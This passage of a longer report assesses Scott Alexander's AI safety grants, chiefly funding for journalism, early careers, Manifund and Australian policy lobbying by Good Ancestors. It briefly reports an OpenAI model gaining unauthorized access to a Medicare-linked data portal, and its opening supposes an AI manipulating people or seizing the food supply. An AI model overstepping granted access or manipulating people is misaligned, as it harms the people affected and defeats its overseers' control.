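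Such a rule would still need a lot of work. An AI could manipulate someone while leaving the boundary formally intact, because lies reach people through their eyes and ears just as true statements do. It could also starve people by taking control of the food supply, without touching anyone. The rule must allow for consent, since a surgeon has to cut through a patient's skin. Bacteria have boundaries too, so someone has to decide which boundaries matter.

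Lakin and Miyazono planned to pass the money on to participants. In 2025, Alexander reported that the workshop had taken place successfully and linked to an account of it. The workshop was already funded before he made the grant, so the effect of his $40,000 has to be judged by the projects that followed rather than by the workshop itself.

Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* lists the grant among its completed projects and describes it as a seed fund for empirical work based on boundaries. Neither entry names the recipients or reports what they found. Delegating the choice of recipients made the grant easier for Alexander to give, but anyone judging its results must first find out whom the fund supported.

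### Journalism

Cillian Crosson received $32,000 in 2024 for Tarbell Voices, part of a fellowship for early-career journalists. Alexander gave almost no reason for the grant beyond saying that the Tarbell Fellowship helps such journalists cover important subjects and that the money would go mainly to its AI program.

The case for funding a journalism fellowship is probably that most voters and politicians learn about AI from the news, and a reporter who understands the subject can inform far more people than a researcher usually does. Developing that knowledge takes time, and a fellowship can pay for some of that time.

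When Alexander looked for results in 2025, he could not find the Voices program, but he found that the fellowship as a whole had completed a first class of seven and was working on its second. Tarbell was therefore active, but it is unclear where the $32,000 went. If Crosson used the money for the main fellowship, it probably paid a small part of the cost. Whether it added to AI coverage would depend on how many fellows kept reporting on AI and how many would have found similar work without Tarbell.

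### Three careers

In 2021, an anonymous doctoral student in computer science received $5,000 to interview for professorships. Universities already paid some of his expenses, but he thought he could do better with money to cover more travel and lost income. Alexander reasoned that people who build movements value positions at top universities, and that this was a cheap chance to get one. The student had a job offer from a top school within a year. By 2025, according to Alexander, the grantee was leading AI safety research at a good university.

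This grant is one of the clearest successes among the AI safety grants, though the student is anonymous, so outsiders have to rely on Alexander's account. The student was already at a top university and ready to apply, so he might have got the job anyway. Even a small effect could justify the cost. If the money raised his chance of a professorship by five percentage points, Alexander paid the equivalent of $100,000 per additional professor, and a professor can train students for decades. But the university would presumably have hired someone else in his place, so the gain for AI safety is the difference between his work and what that other professor would have done.

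Luca De Leo's grant came from an anonymous donor through ACX Grants +. He told Alexander in 2022 that he was "90% sure" applying was "the most pivotal thing I'll ever do." He had started in AI safety research and was interning remotely at an AI charity incubator while he looked for a way to get a U.S. visa. Alexander asked his readers to help. De Leo sent no update in 2025, but Alexander found that he was running the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires.

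De Leo offers stronger evidence than most grantees, because he credits the application with changing his life. But he said this in the first year and may have felt differently later. Exposure from Alexander's blog may also have helped him, since several grantees told Alexander that it was as important to them as the grant. An introduction to people in the field could have been especially valuable for someone starting out in Argentina, far from the main centers of AI safety research.

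In the third case, Alexander gave $10,000 in 2021 to a politician he called S, keeping the details private to avoid hurting S's career. S lost his election, moved into AI safety and now works at what Alexander describes as a well-regarded AI policy think tank. He may have learned something from the campaign that helps him there, but Alexander did not fund it for that purpose.

Sklar made a similar move, and Alexander reported that several people in RaDVaC, an open-source vaccine group that received $100,000 in 2021, had also turned to AI safety. The number of these moves suggests that interest in AI was growing quickly among the kinds of people who apply for ACX Grants, which makes it harder to credit any one of these careers to the earlier grant.

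### From Manifold to Manifund

Alexander's $20,000 grant to James Grugett, Stephen Grugett and Austin Chen in 2021 indirectly affected AI safety funding. They were building a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Anyone could ask a question, and whoever asked it would decide the outcome. Alexander admitted he had no idea how this would turn out.

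The site became Manifold, which uses play money. Within a year, its founders had raised $2.4 million in grants and investment, and by 2025 users had created more than 150,000 markets. The founders also started Manifund and other projects. Alexander considers Manifold one of his biggest successes but wrote that he "probably can't take full credit" for what followed. The team had a working test version before he funded them, and his grant was less than 1 percent of what they had raised a year later. But it came early, when investors had less reason to trust them, so it may have mattered more than its size suggests.

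Manifund's records show $164,000 in 2024 for three of Alexander's AI safety grants: Apart, the boundaries workshop and the Australian policy group Good Ancestors. Manifund has since helped other donors make similar grants. Its *Find funding, fast*, from July 2026, announces a $1 million round for work on catastrophic risks from AI, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Manifund was to provide legal sponsorship and make the payments, and the first reviewers were three people who already give away money through Manifund. One of the round's organizers, Anton Makiievskyi, had helped pay for ACX Grants in 2024. The researcher Leo Gao, who had asked for help with the logistics of small grants, had also made ten grants of $10,000 each, mostly for technical AI safety.

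Most of this money came from donors, who could have found another charity to process it. Manifund offers them speed and less paperwork. It argues that some AI safety funders take months to decide and that an early "yes" can matter a great deal to an applicant. Apart's trouble in 2025 supports the point about delays, but it also shows that applicants need more than a place to ask for money. When the donor questioned Apart's finances, Apart's appeal on Manifund had raised $346 of the $10,000 it needed before Manifund would pay out anything.

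## Policy work in Australia and the European Union

Alexander's largest commitment in AI safety has been to political advocacy in Australia. He also helped fund a team that explains advanced AI to officials in the European Union.

### From Nathan Ashby to Good Ancestors

The first Australian grant went to Nathan Ashby, a political operative who commented on Alexander's blog as AshLael and was "on a first name basis with multiple federal politicians." He wanted to promote effective altruism, either by lobbying or by teaching others to lobby. In 2021, Alexander gave him $90,000 for a year of his time, said he had "no idea what to do with him right now," and asked readers for suggestions.

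Within a year, Ashby had founded the Institute for Effective Policy with Austen Erickson and Susan Pennings. In one of their first campaigns, they sought to amend a bill on a $4.5 billion disaster fund so that the fund could pay for work on longer-term risks. The government also invited them to a national summit on resilience, an invitation Alexander attributed to their work on catastrophic risks.

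The institute later became Good Ancestors, after a change of leadership and what Alexander called "some trial and tribulations." Ashby recommended his colleague Greg Sadler for the next grant, and Sadler received $65,000 in 2024 and another $65,000 in 2025. Sadler had spent 15 years in the Australian public service, where his work included cybersecurity, counterterrorism and the response to COVID-19. By 2025, about 80 percent of the group's effort went to AI safety.

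Good Ancestors divides its work into an "inside game" of meetings with politicians and their advisers, and an "outside game" of working through the media and allies such as churches and unions. In its 2025 funding proposal, it reported about ten times as many meetings with elected officials over the previous year. Some officials said they had heard similar ideas from other people. The group took this as a sign that the outside game was working, though those people may have come up with the ideas independently.

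Open Philanthropy recommended $582,000 for Good Ancestors over two years, compared with Alexander's $65,000. Good Ancestors wrote that without more support it would continue its work at a reduced capacity. It also said that it didn't want more than half its funding to come from one donor, so each dollar from a small donor allowed it to accept another from a large one. On this reasoning, Alexander's grant could have been worth up to $130,000 to the group if a large donor was willing to give more.

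### Why a middle power might matter

Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so an Australian lobbyist has little direct influence over them. Good Ancestors argues that those two countries are preoccupied with racing each other, which gives middle powers a chance to influence AI policy. Alexander gives three reasons to think middle powers could do so. They have some say in the international organizations that set standards. Companies will usually follow a rule in any sizable market if it isn't too burdensome. And AI safety is a small field relative to government spending, so one national institute would expand it significantly.

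The argument about markets is stronger for some rules than for others. A company can report incidents to the Australian government, or release a product later in Australia, without changing anything elsewhere. But if Australia requires a safety test before a model's release, and the company sells the same model everywhere, people in other countries benefit from the test too.

Other governments might also copy Australian policies. A grantmaker on Manifund gave the example of plain tobacco packaging, which began in Australia and spread to more than 20 countries. Governments may find it harder to decide whether to copy AI rules based on their results, because prevented AI disasters are harder to count than smokers.

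When he announced the 2025 grant, Alexander added that Australia is a good base for building influence in small Pacific island nations. About a dozen of these nations are among the UN's 193 members, and each has the same vote as a large country. Together they have enough votes to matter when the count is close, though most General Assembly resolutions are not binding. Participants in Good Ancestors' *AI Governance Summer Fellowship* proposed a more concrete regional plan, in which an Australian AI safety institute would later help neighboring countries build their own expertise.

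### Disaster funding, tax deductions and a declaration

By early 2024, Alexander was crediting Ashby's team with "significant victories" on pandemic preparedness, charitable tax deductions and AI safety. In 2025 he wrote that Good Ancestors had persuaded Australia to sign an international declaration on AI safety and to work with organizations concerned with extreme risks, and had "possibly" extended tax deductions to some effective altruist causes.

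Good Ancestors says it persuaded the government to change the rules of a fund so that grants could address global catastrophic risks. It does not name the fund, but it was probably the disaster fund that Ashby's group had tried to change in 2022. If so, the group has a fairly good claim to credit, because few other organizations are likely to have asked for such a specific change.

Wider tax deductions could bring in a lot of money for the causes that qualify, because a deductible $1,000 gift costs a donor who pays tax at 30 percent only $700. Good Ancestors makes a more modest claim about taxes than Alexander does. It says it secured recommendations in government reviews to widen deductions for animal welfare and catastrophic risks. A government can decline to follow them, and a change in the law would be much stronger evidence of success.

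Alexander did not name the declaration either. Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 and the Seoul Declaration in May 2024. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, supported the first, so Australia would have stood out if it had refused. Good Ancestors says it briefed Australian delegates to international forums. The briefings may have affected what the delegates said there, but they probably didn't decide whether Australia signed.

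### The Senate, the election and the AI Safety Institute

The Australian Senate opened an inquiry into AI in March 2024, a month after Alexander announced Sadler's first grant. Good Ancestors told Alexander that the money helped it testify alongside Google, Microsoft and Facebook, and that it was the only nonprofit to give oral evidence. The second claim is wrong. Gradient Institute's chief executive appeared before the same committee for 45 minutes that May, according to the institute's *Bill Simpson-Young presents to Senate committee* (2024), and the institute's *2025 Impact Report* identifies it as a registered charity. Good Ancestors may have meant only its own session.

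The group's main request to the senators, in *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* (2024), was for a national AI safety institute that would evaluate advanced AI systems, promote research on their safety and work with similar bodies abroad. In January 2025 the group made an economic case to the Treasury in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26*, arguing that Australians would adopt AI faster if they trusted it more.

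Good Ancestors also campaigned before the 2025 federal election through Australians for AI Safety, a public initiative it coordinates. The campaign published a scorecard comparing the parties' positions on AI. In *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence*, it complained that Australia had not set up the AI safety institute it had promised, while Japan, Korea, Britain and Canada already had them. After the election, Good Ancestors claimed in *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* that tens of thousands of people had used the scorecard. Most of them may already have cared about AI, and it is unclear whether any party changed its position because of the scorecard.

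On November 25, 2025, the government announced that it would create the institute. Ministers gave it the job of evaluating emerging AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks, according to the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. Sadler welcomed the decision in Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), which described it as a response to calls from the country's AI safety community since 2023. By July 2026, the governing Australian Labor Party was referring to the institute's "recent establishment" in *AI in Australia's interests* (2026).

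The institute is the government action that most closely matches a Good Ancestors request. The group had asked for one repeatedly, and the institute's evaluation work resembles what the group proposed. But the government had already promised an institute and could copy those in other countries, so it might have acted without the group's pressure. Lobbying could still have affected when the government acted, or helped keep the promise from being forgotten.

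The formal reply to the Senate inquiry does little to settle this. The Australian Government (2026) tabled it on April 1, 2026, more than a year after the committee's final report and four months after announcing the institute. In it, the government thanked everyone who had made a submission or appeared at a hearing. The Australian Government's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) is better evidence of the group's standing. It lists Good Ancestors, along with Gradient Institute, among the Australian contributors to a major scientific report on AI risks.

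### An AI Act and a new regulator

Good Ancestors had less success at first with its other main request, an Australian AI Act. It told Alexander in 2025 that an act was likely that year and that it was preparing for one. In *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia’s AI Safety Deficit*, it called for a law with mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI systems.

Within the government, Ed Husic had concluded from a two-year consultation that Australia needed rules covering the whole economy, while Tim Ayres, the industry minister, preferred to rely on existing regulators. Good Ancestors sought a middle way in *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, arguing that existing regulators could handle some risks if they had enough money and coordination, but that general-purpose AI also created new risks that needed new rules. Ayres's approach prevailed for now. The *Keep Australians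 safe* chapter of the national AI plan lists enforceable industry codes, reviews of particular sectors and changes to existing laws.

In June 2026, an OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government ordered a review in September after OpenAI reported the incident. On November 10, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced mandatory safeguards for companies developing frontier AI, the most advanced models. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and quickly notify the government of incidents. A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties.

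The regulator depends on legislation, so the details could still change. A parliamentary committee was also due to report on November 30 on a wide range of AI questions, including national security and whether existing laws are adequate, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The November plan differs from the act Good Ancestors had requested, which would have covered high-risk AI systems in general. But a law aimed at the developers of the most powerful models may fit the group's concern with catastrophic risks better.

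The Medicare breach is the most obvious cause of the change. Good Ancestors might still have contributed, since its strategy is to prepare proposals and wait for a "policy window" when politicians are ready to act. After a scandal, a minister needs a plan quickly and may choose one that officials already know. Showing that this happened would require tracing a provision back to the group's advice. This would be easier with a more unusual proposal, such as its proposal to the Senate that Australia use its biosecurity import rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA.

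Other organizations were also trying to influence the same ministers. Minderoo Foundation's *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* (2026) describes a meeting at Parliament House that May, attended by Ayres, the deputy prime minister and other members of parliament. With its slogan, "Building trust in AI. Unlocking adoption," Minderoo makes the same economic argument that Good Ancestors had made to the Treasury.

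The new rules might also prevent little harm. In The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), the software researcher Chetan Arora welcomed them but pointed out that the government receives a report only after a breach has happened. He blamed the Medicare incident partly on an AI agent with a vague goal and no instruction to stop when it was denied access. He wanted companies to document what each agent may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what it must never do.

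### How much credit the lobbying deserves

In 2025, before the government announced either the institute or the regulator, Alexander estimated that his grantees had moved Australia from a "50th percentile to 60th percentile outcome" in how seriously it took extreme risks from AI. One way to read this is that he thought Australian policy took these risks more seriously than it would have in about 60 of 100 possible outcomes without the grants, up from 50. The estimate was a judgment rather than a calculation, and he listed the shift as an intermediate result because better policy is useful only if it eventually prevents harm.

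Alexander also thought that Good Ancestors' achievements alone went "a substantial way to paying back the cost of all ACX Grants." The first two rounds had cost about $3 million, including $155,000 for the Australian work. To repay all of that, the Australian work would have to be worth about 19 times what he had spent on it. This is possible if a small group can affect national policy, but the calculation treats all of the benefit as a result of his money. If Open Philanthropy's larger grants paid for much of the work, his share of the benefit is smaller.

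Alexander also worried that lobbyists may just be better than scientists at making their work sound successful. Another of his concerns was that politicians like to please people, so they may encourage an advocate in a meeting and then do what they had already planned. Both problems apply to Good Ancestors, whose evidence includes the number of meetings it held and officials' private use of its briefs. The group says it cannot share all of its evidence publicly. Sadler's years in government may help him tell real interest from politeness, but people outside those meetings cannot check his judgment.

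Alexander had also spoken to grantmakers who had funded another lobbying group that looked excellent. They worried that it was doing more harm than good by drawing attention away from groups that might be more effective. The same could happen in Australia, where a minister may have time for only one or two AI safety organizations. However, Good Ancestors has worked with potential rivals. Its page on the Senate inquiry includes the opening statement of another organization, Harmony Intelligence, and the group runs its public campaign under a shared name. Alexander described himself as "encouraged but wary" about lobbying and funded Sadler again that autumn.

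### Scenarios for European policymakers

Bengusu Ozcan works at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank whose team writes scenarios about advanced AI and presents them to EU policymakers. In 2025, Alexander gave her $30,000 toward the team's facilities and administration and a quantitative dashboard to accompany the presentations. He wrote that he had been encouraged by the US reception of *AI 2027*, a scenario about how AI might overtake people within a few years. Its success suggested that a detailed story could interest people who would not read a technical report.

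Scenario writers start from the present, assume a rate of AI progress, and work out how companies and governments might respond. In a briefing, policymakers can then ask what they would do at each point. Suppose that in 2028 an American company has AI that can do most of its own research. Would European regulators know about it, and could they inspect it? What would happen to European hospitals that depended on the company's models if a trade dispute cut them off? Officials can find gaps in their powers this way even if they think 2028 is much too early.

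They may mistakenly remember the story as a prediction. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as told. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11 percent. A dashboard could help if it lets people change an assumption, such as the speed of AI progress, and see how the results change, but it could also make rough guesses look more precise than they are.

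The market argument made for Australia applies more strongly to the EU, which is a much larger market and already has an AI Act. Ozcan's audience may include people who will interpret or revise those rules, so a useful briefing could affect companies outside Europe. But her team, like Good Ancestors, has difficulty showing that a meeting changed a decision.

Ozcan's grant came too late to be included in Alexander's progress reports, but they describe a similar project from 2024. An adviser to a European government received $7,000 to teach forecasting to EU policymakers. The original plan failed, but by 2025 the adviser was working with an EU think tank and had been running workshops for policymakers for two months.
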